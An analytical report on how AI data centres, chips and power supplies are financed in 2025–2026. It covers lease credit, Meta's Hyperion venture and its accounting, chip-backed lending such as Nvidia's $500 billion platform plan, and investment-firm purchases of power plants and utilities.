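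Even so, these descriptions came from firms that want investors to stay calm, and they leave gaps. In the EconoTimes summary, only Ares says its tenants have no right to terminate. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner warns that a long contract does not make up for weak termination rights, since a tenant that can leave in year five has in effect signed for five years. "Investment grade" also covers a wide range, from the strongest companies down to Oracle, which is one step from losing that status. Very few companies are worth $2.5 trillion, so an average that high means Blackstone's rent comes largely from a handful of tenants. This makes default unlikely but leaves the firm exposed if one or two of them decide they have enough space.

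A long lease is also of limited help until the data centre is operating. The rating agency Moody's warned in the same month that delays in construction or power supply, or a tenant that is not ready to move in, can postpone the rent and make refinancing harder. Moody's wants analysts to check whether a site is operating and generating cash, since a finished building may have neither electricity nor paying users.

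### Tenants with weaker credit, and backstops

AI developers and neoclouds need the same kind of buildings as hyperscalers, but a lender cannot be as confident that these tenants will still be paying rent in ten years. The lender will usually shorten the loan, raise the interest rate and demand a higher coverage ratio, each of which reduces the amount it will lend.

The same $90 million of income supports a smaller loan if it comes from a neocloud with a ten-year lease. A lender that charges 9.75% and wants income of 1.5 times the payments will advance $373 million, compared with $626 million for a hyperscaler on a 15-year lease. The developer of a $1 billion building must then find $627 million of equity instead of $374 million, even if the building is identical.

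The terms for the neocloud are assumptions, but lenders have reason to be wary of such tenants. CoreWeave's chip loan of August 2026 lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). Even a link to a rich company may not be enough to reassure them. Campbell, in *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours*, reports trouble with data-centre debt connected to Jane Street, a trading firm that is a large buyer of AI computing.

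A backstop, which is a third party's promise to pay the rent or the debt if the tenant or borrower fails to, narrows the gap. If a company with a strong credit rating backed all of the neocloud's rent, the lender could return to a 7.75% rate and a ratio of 1.25, and the loan would grow from $373 million to $489 million. It would still be smaller than the hyperscaler's because the neocloud's lease is shorter.

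Google has promised to pay part of Fluidstack's rent at Lake Mariner if Fluidstack doesn't. Lenders can treat that part much like rent from Google itself, but for the rest they still depend on Fluidstack or on finding another tenant. Google has a reason to help because the Google chips that Anthropic is leasing need buildings to house them.

Google has also backed the leases on Anthropic's data centre in Kentucky. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* that such a backstop can secure rights to the capacity as well as protect lenders, so that it comes to resemble ownership if AI revenue arrives late. How far this holds depends on the contract. A company that has to pay another's rent will want the use of the building in return, much as Broadcom could take over Anthropic's chip lease. Such a right gives the backer no say over the machines as long as the tenant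 pays, but if the tenant fails, a technology company may end up with the capacity even though an investment firm owns the building or has lent against it.

### Hyperion

Hyperion, Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, has a tenant with excellent credit but a lease of only four years. By the calculation above, four years of rent from a $1 billion building would support a loan of $240 million. Hyperion still raised more debt than the buildings were expected to cost.

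In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture to own the campus, with funds managed by Blue Owl holding 80% and Meta 20%. The partners agreed to split about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions. These costs cover the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips. Meta contributed land and half-built structures, Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took out about $3 billion.

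Most of Blue Owl's share of the funding was borrowed. Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity, according to a Bloomberg story in Business Standard. AI CERTs reports $2.2 billion of equity and $27.3 billion of debt, which has an interest rate of about 6.6%, a final maturity in 2049 and an A+ rating from S&P. Blue Owl's investors therefore obtained 80% of a $27 billion project with less than a tenth of that amount in equity.

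The total is well above the $21.6 billion that Blue Owl's funds owe as their share of the costs. Most of the remainder probably pays the interest, about $1.8 billion a year, until Meta starts paying rent in 2029.

Funds run by the bond manager Pimco were the majority investors in the debt, according to Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm that advised them. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025). Bond investors financed Hyperion's construction from the beginning, whereas the buildings described above started with bank loans and moved to bonds later.

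Meta (2026) reports in its accounts to 31 March that rent for the first four-year term is about $12.31 billion, or $3.1 billion a year. Meta can renew the lease for up to 20 years in total but is not obliged to. If all the rent from the first term went to the bondholders, they would still be owed about $22 billion in 2033.

Meta closed this gap with a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, it will pay the difference if the property is then worth less than a set threshold. The thresholds initially total about $28 billion and decline over time. *The coming debt deluge?*, a post on the analyst's blog MBI Deep Dives, describes the guarantee as Meta's way of persuading the venture to accept such short leases.

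The size and timing of the guarantee suggest that it is mainly meant to protect the lenders. The opening threshold is slightly higher than the debt. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations, so if all the leases start in 2029, it covers every date when Meta could decline to renew (2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045). If Meta stays after 2045, its last term ends in 2049, the year the bonds mature, so bondholders can rely on either Meta's rent or its guarantee at every stage.

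### Who loses if Meta leaves in 2033

The loss depends on what the campus is worth when Meta leaves. This illustration assumes the threshold has fallen to $25 billion, $23 billion of debt remains, and the debt has first claim on everything the venture receives.

| Value of the campus in 2033 | Meta's guarantee payment | Left for the owners after repaying the debt | Lenders' loss if the guarantee did not apply |
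|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | nil | $7 billion | nil |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| $10 billion | $15 billion | $2 billion | $13 billion |

If AI companies still want the space, the campus keeps its value and Meta can leave without paying anything. The owners then sell it or lease it to someone else, and Blue Owl's funds take most of the gain. If demand has collapsed, Meta pays the difference between the campus's value and the threshold. The owners still lose much of their investment, but Meta covers all of any further fall, so if the value drops from $20 billion to $10 billion, Meta pays another $10 billion.

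Lenders lose money only if Meta cannot pay or the guarantee does not apply. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the guarantee would apply because neither Meta's announcement nor its quarterly accounts list the conditions. The two sides might also disagree about the value of a vast campus in rural Louisiana built for a single tenant.

Meta has also taken on much of the construction risk. According to findvalue23's *Study*, an investor's account of the terms, Meta must cover costs above 105% of the budget. It must also start paying full rent on schedule even if the buildings are late, in exchange for credits that it recovers gradually.

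Blue Owl's funds are the legal majority owners, but Meta decides how the campus is used. Meta manages construction, looks after the property and can choose to stay for 20 years. Blue Owl could not lease the space to OpenAI in 2033 even if OpenAI offered to pay more. It gains real influence over who uses the capacity only if Meta gives up its lease, which Meta is most likely to do when few other companies want the space either.

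### Whether the debt is hidden

Meta does not include the venture's debt on its balance sheet. Under American accounting rules, a company must consolidate an entity of this kind if it has power over the activities that most affect the entity's results and also stands to take a significant share of the gains or losses. Meta's guarantee of up to $28 billion exposes it to potentially significant losses, so its case for not consolidating the venture depends on the claim that it lacks that power.

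Meta judged that decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants or selling individual properties, have the greatest effect, and that it does not control them. This judgement is debatable because those decisions become important only if Meta leaves. Until then, the results depend heavily on building and running the campus, which Meta does under contract.

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for areas that required especially difficult judgement. *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in the capital-markets magazine IFR, asks how a debt can be off Meta's balance sheet when Meta is so clearly exposed to it. The column also reports that Moody's criticised hyperscalers in February 2026 for disclosures that might not show their full liabilities.

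The amounts are large enough to change how indebted Meta looks. In March 2026 it had $58.75 billion of long-term debt, and Hyperion's bonds would have added 46%. Meta's balance sheet showed only its $2.37 billion stake in the venture. It included nothing for the guarantee, because Meta did not consider a payment probable, or for the rent, because the leases had not begun.

The notes to the same accounts give Meta's maximum possible loss as $45.99 billion, counting its stake, future contributions, the first term's rent and the full guarantee. Because this figure is disclosed, "hidden" is too strong a word. The timing is a more serious weakness, because a guarantee payment becomes probable when data centres are losing value. The liability would therefore appear on the balance sheet just as Meta's other AI investments were doing badly.

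Supporters of these structures say that they lower borrowing costs and place each risk with an investor willing to bear it. Developers clearly benefit from the lower costs, because a hyperscaler's signature lets a new company with no record borrow for 15 or 20 years. But Meta paid more on the Hyperion bonds than on its own, IFR notes. Within days the Hyperion bonds had risen above 110% of face value, giving Pimco a paper profit of about $2 billion, according to CRE Daily's *AI Infrastructure Drives $2B Pimco Profit in Meta Debt Deal*. On a rough calculation, that rise means investors would have accepted an interest rate about one percentage point lower, which would have saved some $270 million a year.

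In return for the extra cost, Meta gained the right to leave after four years and kept its reported debt lower. It is debatable whether this is good for its shareholders. MBI Deep Dives argues that debt on a company's own balance sheet imposes a useful discipline, which the company can escape by using outside partners.

The argument about risk is convincing for an ordinary 15-year lease. The tenant commits to the rent, the landlord bears the risk of delays and of the building standing empty after the lease ends, and lenders accept a modest return because the loan is fairly safe. At Hyperion, outside investors supplied nearly all the cash, but Meta kept most of the risk of cost overruns, delays and falling values.

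IFR doubted that other companies could rely on Hyperion as a template, because another auditor might reject the same accounting. Meta used the structure again five months later, in July 2026, when it announced a $14 billion venture with BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). BlackRock's funds will own 80% of the campus and Meta 20%, the same split as in Hyperion. The leases last four years and can be extended four times, and the guarantee threshold is $13 billion against $12.5 billion of debt. Meta will be the only occupant when the campus begins to open in 2028.

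## How AI chips became collateral

The $27 billion for Hyperion does not include chips, the most expensive part of a site. Hyperscalers can buy chips with cash or ordinary bonds, but neoclouds and AI developers often cannot, so since 2023 they have borrowed using the chips as collateral.

### How a chip loan differs from a building loan

In a chip loan, the lender pays for most of the chips and takes them as collateral. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips and sell them or rent them out. The lender usually also takes a claim on the customer's contract, as it does when lending against a building.

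Chips lose value much faster than buildings, so lenders want their money back sooner. Suppose a company borrows $800 million at 8% and repays it in equal yearly instalments. Over 20 years, a plausible term for a building, it pays about $81 million a year. Over five years, a typical term for chips, it pays about $200 million a year. A company borrowing against chips therefore needs a customer that pays a great deal from the first year.

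In the lender's favour, chips can be moved to any suitable site, whereas a campus in rural Louisiana is worth only what someone will pay to be there. Suitable sites are hard to find, though, because Nvidia's newest systems are liquid-cooled racks that need far more power and cooling than most older data centres can supply. A lender that takes over a large cluster may therefore do better to leave it running and look for a new customer, but it would need the landlord's cooperation to do so.

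### The deals before Nvidia's plan

CoreWeave, a neocloud that began as a cryptocurrency miner, took out the first large loan of this kind in August 2023. Blackstone and the investment firm Magnetar led a group that lent it $2.3 billion against Nvidia's H100 chips, and in May 2024 the same two firms led a second loan of $7.5 billion. CoreWeave could draw the money in stages as it installed chips for customers that had already signed contracts. Its largest customer was Microsoft, so the lenders were relying on Microsoft's payments as well as the chips. It is hard to say how much they would have lent against the chips alone.

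The interest margin on CoreWeave's chip loans fell from about 9.6 percentage points above the benchmark rate in 2023 to 4 points on a $2.6 billion loan in July 2025. Lenders had evidently grown more comfortable with the collateral, although CoreWeave was by then also larger and publicly traded.

Unlike CoreWeave, which owned the chips it borrowed against, xAI leased chips. Valor Equity Partners, an early investor in Elon Musk's companies, set up a fund to buy $5.4 billion of Nvidia chips and other equipment and lease them to xAI. In January 2026, Apollo announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for the purchase. Nvidia also invested in Valor's fund. The financing covered about 65% of the price, so at the start the equipment could have lost about a third of its value and still sold for enough to repay the lenders.

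Blackstone has also moved from lending against chips to owning them. In May 2026 it announced a joint venture with Google, a new company that will sell computing. Blackstone promised to spend $5 billion on 500 megawatts of Google's TPU chips, according to Campbell's *Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing*. Anthropic's TPUs cost about $35 billion for a little over a gigawatt, and at that rate 500 megawatts would cost around $17 billion, so the $5 billion is probably Blackstone's equity, with debt to cover the rest. As an owner, Blackstone can influence which customers get the chips.

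The largest of these deals came in June 2026, when Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone launched the AI XPV Platform. Its first $35 billion pays for TPUs that Anthropic is leasing at sites run by Fluidstack. Converge Digest's *Broadcom, Apollo, and Blackstone Launch AI XPV Platform* reports that Apollo led this round, Blackstone's credit and insurance business joined it, and the partners aim to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At the first round's price per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would take about $700 billion, and the partners have not said they have raised more than the first $35 billion.

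The platform finances only chips that Broadcom helps design, which are harder to resell than Nvidia's. Most AI developers already use Nvidia's software, and every large cloud company rents out Nvidia chips. Far fewer companies have adapted their models to run on TPUs. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would have few possible customers for the chips, which helps explain why Broadcom had to back most of the debt.

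| Deal | Owner of the chips | Main financiers | User | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's first loans, 2023 and 2024 | CoreWeave | Blackstone, Magnetar | CoreWeave's customers | $2.3 billion and $7.5 billion |
| xAI lease, January 2026 | Valor's fund | Apollo's funds | xAI | $5.4 billion of equipment, $3.5 billion of financing |
| Google venture, May 2026 | joint company | Blackstone | customers of the joint company | $5 billion from Blackstone |
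| Broadcom platform, June 2026 | special-purpose company | Apollo, Blackstone | Anthropic | first $35 billion |
| Nvidia's platforms, August 2026 | special-purpose companies, still to be formed | Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs, KKR | Nvidia's customers | target of more than $500 billion |

Apollo and Blackstone each appear in at least three of the five rows, with chips from competing designers. A developer that wants to borrow against Nvidia's or Google's chips is likely to deal with at least one of the two firms.

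### Nvidia's $500 billion plan

On 10 August 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced partnerships with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion "over time" for AI infrastructure. The companies had signed memorandums of understanding, but the partnerships still depended on final agreements. The announcement gave no deadline or breakdown by firm.

A gigawatt's computing equipment costs about $39 billion, so $500 billion would equip about 13 gigawatts. Nvidia explained in a separate post that the $500 billion was not its own revenue or a single fund, and that no one customer had a claim on it. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that executives indicated many deals already under way would count towards the total, so some of the money may not be new.

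A person familiar with the plan described to Brush and colleagues how a deal would work:

1. A special-purpose vehicle sells debt to investors, possibly tens of billions of dollars at a time, through private placements or bonds.
2. It uses the money to buy Nvidia's systems and leases them to one of Nvidia's customers.
3. The customer's rent pays the interest and repays the debt.
4. If the customer fails, the vehicle can lease the systems to someone else.

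Goldman Sachs, the only bank among the six, hopes to lead the sale of the public bonds. In *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized*, Axios expects much of the money to come through securitisation, in which a firm pools many loans and sells shares of the pool.

Nvidia, not the investment firms, controls the supply of chips under this plan. Axios reports that each firm will assess possible deals one by one and submit allocation requests to Nvidia. The firm then divides what it receives among its own businesses, such as its credit funds and its insurance arm. A developer therefore needs one of the firms to agree to lend and Nvidia to agree to supply. A developer that Apollo turns down can try the other five firms or a bank, but it has no other source of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also chose the lenders. Huang said he had approached only these six and that none had refused. The announcement included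 no rule for choosing between competing requests.

Nvidia says it may support some deals, chosen project by project, by covering "up to 25% of an opportunity" if the chips are worth less than expected. It says this is much less than other chip financings have offered, and it is much less than Broadcom promised Anthropic's lenders. If Nvidia gave the full 25% on all $500 billion, it could owe up to $125 billion, or about six months of profit at its recent rate.

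### When a chip loan is under-secured

A lender is under-secured when the collateral would sell for less than the borrower still owes. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the chips lose value and how quickly the borrower repays. The table shows two rates of decline in resale value for chips that cost $1 billion and back the $800 million loan from the earlier example, at 8% over five years.

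| End of year | Still owed | Resale value, falling 20% a year | Resale value, falling 40% a year | Shortfall at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $664 million | $800 million | $600 million | $64 million |
| 2 | $516 million | $640 million | $360 million | $156 million |
| 3 | $357 million | $512 million | $216 million | $141 million |
| 4 | $186 million | $410 million | $130 million | $56 million |
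| 5 | nil | $328 million | $78 million | nil |

If the chips lose 20% of their value each year, the lender is covered throughout. If they lose 40%, the loan exceeds the chips' value from the first year until the final payment, and the shortfall is largest at the end of the second year. The lender stays covered if the annual loss is below about 28%, or about 34% if the loan is 65% of the chips' price, as in the xAI deal.

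Neither rate is extreme. After five years, a company that writes chips off evenly over six years values them at 17% of their purchase price, compared with 33% in the slower case. In the faster case, the chips are worth 13% of their purchase price after four years, roughly what sceptics such as Michael Burry expect.

Under-secured lenders lose nothing as long as the borrower keeps paying. But chip values are most likely to fall sharply when demand for computing is weak, which is also when a neocloud is most likely to default. Several lenders might then sell the same model of chip at once, pushing prices down further.

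How much Nvidia's support would help depends on what "25% of an opportunity" means, which Nvidia has not defined. Here are three possible meanings, applied to a borrower that defaults while the chips are losing 40% of their value a year.

| Nvidia's promise | Lender's loss, default after year 2 | After year 3 | After year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | $156 million | $141 million | $56 million |
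| It pays a quarter of the lender's loss | $117 million | $106 million | $42 million |
| It guarantees that the chips are worth at least 25% of their original price | $156 million | $107 million | nil |
| It pays all losses up to 25% of the original price | nil | nil | nil |

The most generous guarantee protects the lender completely, but a guaranteed minimum of 25% gives no protection in the second year, when the gap is largest. Many residual value guarantees also apply only on a set date, such as the end of a lease. That kind of guarantee would be worthless to this lender, because the borrower will have repaid everything by then.

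Support at the end of a lease is more useful if the borrower leaves part of the loan unpaid until then. Leaving a final lump sum of $250 million lowers the borrower's yearly payment from $200 million to $158 million. If the chips lose 20% of their value a year, they will sell for $328 million, which covers the lump sum. If they lose 40% a year, they will sell for $78 million, and Nvidia would have to pay the remaining $172 million if it had guaranteed the full lump sum.

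The customer's yearly cost is a fifth lower, although Nvidia has not reduced its price. Felix Wang, an analyst at Hedgeye Risk Management, told Brush and colleagues the same about the plan and added that it makes future demand more sensitive to credit conditions. Slower repayment also reduces the lender's protection. With the lump sum, the largest shortfall in the 40% case grows from $156 million to $280 million, more than Nvidia would cover even under the most generous version.

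### Whether old chips keep their value

Nvidia bases its case on how its older chips have performed. The A100, introduced in 2020, is still in commercial use, and customers continue to reserve it for several years at a time. Nvidia thinks its economic life could reach nearly a decade. One-year contracts for the H100, the chip that backed CoreWeave's first loan, rose from about $1.70 an hour per chip in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The median hourly price without a long commitment rose from about $2.00 in October 2025 to $2.70 in June 2026.

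Nvidia has an interest in persuading lenders, but these figures agree with FactSet's finding that rents for chips three to six years old have held up. They are good evidence against the claim that AI chips become worthless in three years.

They are weaker evidence that a lender is safe. Nvidia's series starts at a low point. CoreWeave's list price for an H100 was above $4 an hour in 2023, when the chip was new and scarce, so rents had roughly halved by October 2025 and have since recovered perhaps a third of the loss. (A list price and a market median are not strictly comparable.) A fall by half in two years is about 29% a year, close to the dividing line in the example. Resale value can also fall while rents hold steady, because an older chip has fewer years left to earn rent. A five-year loan is most exposed in its second and third years, so a chip that still has some use in its sixth year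 does little to protect the lender.

Newer chips are the most predictable threat to the collateral's value. Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a generation called Feynman in 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). A lender that finances Vera Rubin systems in late 2026 would therefore face two newer products by about the time its exposure is greatest. Hyperscalers are also switching faster, and put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell.

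How much new chips reduce the value of old ones depends on what else is scarce. If developers cannot get enough chips, they will keep renting old ones. If chips are plentiful but grid connections are not, an owner earns more by replacing old racks with new ones that do more work per megawatt. The owner would then have to find another site with spare power for the old chips or sell them at a low price. Nvidia argues that its software updates keep making installed chips more productive, but customers still pay much more for a gigawatt of the latest systems, which suggests that updates cannot close the whole gap.

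More efficient AI models could also reduce the need for chips. Axios lists this, along with political limits on data centres, among the risks that the financing plans don't account for. The effect on chip values is hard to predict because efficiency also makes AI cheaper. If a model needs a tenth of the computing for each answer, people may use it more than ten times as much. H100 rents rose in the first half of 2026 even though models were becoming more efficient, so growth in use seems to have outweighed the efficiency gains so far. But this evidence comes only from a boom, and no lender has yet had to sell a large number of AI chips when demand was falling.

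Nvidia's plan resembles aircraft leasing, but the main weakness of the comparison is that the future value of AI chips is harder to predict. Airliners fly for 20 years or more, new models are rare, and lenders have decades of resale prices that include several recessions. Lenders have no comparable price history for AI chips.

### What lenders had accepted by December 2026

Lenders were less confident than Nvidia. Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting, describes bankers and asset managers who doubted that chips could serve as long-term collateral and wanted larger guarantees. Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management said Wall Street was "much more conservative" than Nvidia about whether chips can earn money for a decade. Three banking sources outside the original group said Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal, or the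 deals might need revenue from customers with investment-grade credit.

Requiring a contract with a company like Microsoft would undercut much of the plan's purpose. Nvidia presents the platforms as a way to help companies that have demand for computing but cannot raise money cheaply. With such a requirement, lenders would mostly be relying on the customer's credit, as CoreWeave's lenders relied on Microsoft's in 2023, and a start-up without such a customer would be no better off.

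In September 2026, Nvidia was in early talks with insurers about sharing the risk, according to *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips* (Dina, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting. Under one proposal, if a neocloud defaulted on a loan and its chips sold for less than the debt, the insurer would pay the lender the difference. In the example above, that difference would be $156 million at the end of the second year. Nvidia has given at least one insurer data on how fast its chips lose value. Start-ups also insure big chip buyers against their chips losing value faster than expected. Insurance capacity is limited, however, because many large insurers already have as much exposure to AI companies as they will accept.

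Neither Nvidia nor its six partners appear to have announced a completed deal under the platforms by early December 2026. Sources told Reuters in October that tens of billions of dollars of loans were being prepared, probably with strong guarantees and customer contracts. Chip lending continued outside the platforms. Lambda, a neocloud in which Nvidia has invested, borrowed $917 million in August to buy Nvidia's chips and later signed $1 billion of private debt for another chip deal.

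Nvidia's accounts also suggest that the platforms had hardly started. Its guarantees for partners could cost it up to $118 billion, and it had paid nothing under them by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Up to $105 billion of that total is for data-centre construction for OpenAI, which Nvidia agreed to support separately. The remaining $13 billion covers all other partners, far less than the $125 billion that full support for the $500 billion plan could require.

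Huang resigned in November, and his interim successor, finance chief Colette Kress, has been more cautious. She told analysts that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies it would help to finance. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) adds that she reportedly cut the OpenAI guarantee from a proposed $250 billion to $105 billion. The guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, so Nvidia owes nothing if the project stalls before then. In exchange, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia's equipment at the Ohio campus.

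## Investment firms' purchases of power plants and utilities

A developer that already has a tenant, a building and a chip loan can still wait years for the electricity its data centre needs. *53亿美元涌入场外供电*, a Chinese-language report by 龙 on power for data centres, cites an estimate by the rating agency Fitch that a new grid-connected plant and its high-voltage lines usually take five to ten years. A typical chip loan would have run its full term by then. According to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Private equity's AI gold rush comes at a cost* (2026), KKR has noted that data-centre owners with grid access and full permits have an advantage. Several investment firms that own data centres have since bought into the power supply.

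### Utilities, independent plants and on-site generation

A regulated utility has a monopoly on delivering electricity in its area. A state commission sets the utility's prices to cover its costs plus a permitted return on the money its owners have invested in lines and plants. The utility must normally serve any customer who asks, but it has considerable influence over how soon a large new customer gets connected.

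An independent power plant sells electricity to the grid, at market prices or under contract, and has no monopoly. Its owner can affect the price of electricity but does not decide which data centres get a connection. Vistra, the power partner of KKR's Helix, mainly runs such plants.

On-site generation, which the industry calls "behind the meter", feeds a data centre directly, so the centre can open without waiting for a grid connection, though it may then depend on a single supplier. 龙 reports that Williams, an American gas pipeline company, brought its first 200 megawatts of on-site power into service less than 18 months after the project's commercial launch.

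| Company | Type of power | Investment firms and partners | What they get | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | on-site gas | Blackstone, Apollo, KKR | 49% of five projects, without control | agreed July 2026 |
| VoltaGrid | on-site gas | Blackstone, with Halliburton | shares for $1 billion | announced May 2026 |
| Bloom Energy | on-site fuel cells | Brookfield | right to finance projects, up to $25 billion | limit raised June 2026 |
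| ALLETE | utility | BlackRock's GIP, Canada's national pension investor | whole company | bought 2025 |
| AES | utilities and independent plants | BlackRock's GIP, EQT and others | whole company | completed 2 December 2026 |
| TXNM Energy | utility | Blackstone | whole company, if approved | awaiting New Mexico's decision |

### Paying for plants beside the data centre

Williams announced in July 2026 that a group led by Blackstone's credit and insurance business would pay $5.34 billion for 49% of five gas-fired projects. The other members of the group are Apollo and insurance accounts that KKR manages. All five projects are in Ohio, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Williams Sells 49% of Five Ohio Gas-Fired Power Plants for $5.34B* (2026).

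About $4.4 billion of the money covers 49% of the construction cost, and the other $0.9 billion goes to Williams. The whole programme therefore costs about $9 billion for roughly 2.6 gigawatts, or $3.5 billion a gigawatt. That is far less than the $55 billion cost of a one-gigawatt AI site, but the rest of the site cannot earn revenue without power.

The 49% stake gives the investment firms little power over who gets the electricity, because Williams keeps 51% and makes the commercial and operating decisions. The deal also limits the firms' profit. When their share of the cash exceeds a target return, the excess reduces the balance of their investment, and between years 7 and 14 Williams can buy them out for the remaining balance.

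If the target return is 8% and the firms receive $700 million a year, $427 million of the first year's payment is their return and $273 million reduces the balance. After seven years the balance would be about $2.9 billion, and Williams could buy back 49% of the plants for that sum even if that share were worth much more. The firms are legally part-owners, but their position is close to a lender's.

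In May 2026, Blackstone and the oilfield services company Halliburton announced that they would invest $1 billion in shares of VoltaGrid, which builds and runs gas-fired power generation for data centres. The investment is less restricted than the Williams deal, which covers only five projects, because VoltaGrid's shareholders can gain from every site it adds.

Brookfield finances equipment for customers of Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that turn gas into electricity without burning it. In autumn 2025 Brookfield agreed to provide up to $5 billion for projects that use the cells at AI data centres, and in June 2026 Bloom announced that the limit had risen to $25 billion. Both figures are limits, not amounts already spent. At Williams's cost per gigawatt, $25 billion would pay for about seven gigawatts, although fuel cells may cost more or less than gas plants.

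In July 2026 the developer Industrial Development Funding and the investment firm Oaktree announced $1.7 billion for a smaller project using Bloom fuel cells at a data centre belonging to the neocloud Nebius. Oaktree supplies minority equity, the Japanese bank MUFG leads the senior debt, and Nebius pays Bloom for the electricity.

### A plant that outlasts its contract

A power plant can run for decades, but an AI company may not want to commit to buying its power for that long. Carl Bivens, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, said investors increasingly ask large cloud companies for contracts of 10 to 15 years, with options to renew for another five. The owner must either recover the full cost of the plant during the contract or risk not finding another buyer afterwards.

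Williams (2026) expects to spend about $17 billion on just over five gigawatts of projects, or about $3.4 billion a gigawatt. The table shows what an owner would have to charge each year, excluding fuel and running costs, to recover that amount and earn an 8% return. The last column assumes the owner instead sets its charge as if the customer would stay for 30 years.

| Length of contract | Yearly charge to recover the full cost | Cost still unrecovered if the owner charges the 30-year rate |
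|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $507 million | $2.97 billion |
| 15 years | $397 million | $2.59 billion |
| 20 years | $346 million | $2.03 billion |
| 30 years | $302 million | nil |

An owner that sets its price to recover a plant's cost over 30 years, but loses its customer after 15, will have recovered only about a quarter of what it spent, because most of the early payments go towards its return. Charging enough to recover the full cost in ten years would add $205 million to the customer's annual bill, less than 2% of the roughly $11.5 billion a year that a one-gigawatt site and its equipment cost. An AI developer short of power can afford that, so the risk of losing a customer early need not stop on-site plants from being built. The owner still needs a customer who can keep paying for at least ten years.

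Suppliers with financially strong customers can also get longer contracts. On 2 December 2026, Williams announced a 2.5-gigawatt plant in Texas for an investment-grade hyperscaler. The first power is due in late 2028, and the contract lasts 20 years from the completion of the final phase in 2030.

Nik Nunes, who runs Industrial Development Funding, argues that an on-site power plant keeps its value even if the data centre needs less power, because after six to eight years the owner has paid off much of the cost and can sell power to the grid or to other buyers. But many on-site plants were built because no grid connection was available, and without one they have nobody else to sell to. Fuel cells and small gas engines have an advantage because owners can move them to another site.

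The mismatch is more worrying for households when a utility builds the plant, because a utility usually spreads the cost over several decades and all its customers. If it builds a gigawatt of capacity for a data centre that leaves after 15 years, the remaining customers could have to pay off the $2.59 billion, unless the data centre's contract or the state commission assigns the loss to someone else.

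The funds may also sell a plant before its contract ends. The campaign group cites an OECD finding that some private equity-style infrastructure funds hold assets for only four or five years. A fund that sells a plant five years into a 15-year contract has to persuade the buyer that the remaining ten years of guaranteed income, and whatever the plant earns afterwards, justify the price.

### The utility purchases

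A utility's profits grow with its investment. If it spends $1 billion on new lines, half of it the owners' money, and the commission allows a 10% return on that half, the owners earn $50 million a year. Data centres give utilities reason to build a lot. This makes utilities attractive to infrastructure funds, whether or not the firm running the fund owns data centres. It is also the main reason consumer groups expect higher bills.

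BlackRock's GIP and Canada's national pension investor bought ALLETE, the parent of Minnesota Power, after Minnesota's utilities commission approved the sale in October 2025. Minnesota Power has 150,000 customers in the north-east of the state. A freeze on its rates expired one year after the purchase, according to Focal News' *Federal Regulators Approve BlackRock's $33.4 Billion AES Acquisition* (2026).

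In early November 2026 Minnesota Power asked to raise its rates by 17.8%, or $134 million a year, which would add about $24 to an average household's monthly bill. It also asked for an interim increase of about 15% from January. *Minnesota Power Files For Rate Increase* (Strandberg, 2026) reports that the full review could take a year or longer and that customers would get refunds with interest if the final increase is smaller than the interim one.

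The request has causes that any owner would have faced. The Timberjay's *Minnesota Power seeks $1.34 million rate increase* reports that the company, which makes about two-thirds of its sales to industrial customers, has lost revenue because one local iron mine has shut for the long term and another has partly closed. Inflation and spending on the grid have also raised its costs. Bill credits will offset about 70% of the interim increase in 2027. Still, the timing suits the critics' case, and Hudson Kingston of the campaign group CURE said the new owners "didn't waste any time". The size of the request alone does not show how much of it, if any, is due to the change of owner. The commission's decision on how much profit to allow will be better evidence.

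**AES** is a much larger company, with utilities in Indiana and Ohio and more than 32 gigawatts of power plants around the world. GIP and the Swedish investment firm EQT lead the group that bought it, which also includes the Californian public pension fund CalPERS and the Qatar Investment Authority. AES (2026) announced the completion of the sale on 2 December. The buyers paid $10.7 billion for the shares, or about $35.1 billion including debt, according to secwatch.observer's *AES completes $35.1B GIP/EQT take-private; Falú named CEO, Gluski chairman* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing.

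The deal needed approval from several authorities. Ohio regulators approved it in September (Schroeder, *Regulators approve sale of AES Ohio to private equity firms*, 2026). In October, the European Commission cleared the purchase without conditions, and New York's Public Service Commission ruled that the deal needed no further review there (secwatch.observer, *AES merger clears EU Commission and NYPSC*, 2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, gave the final approval on 17 November.

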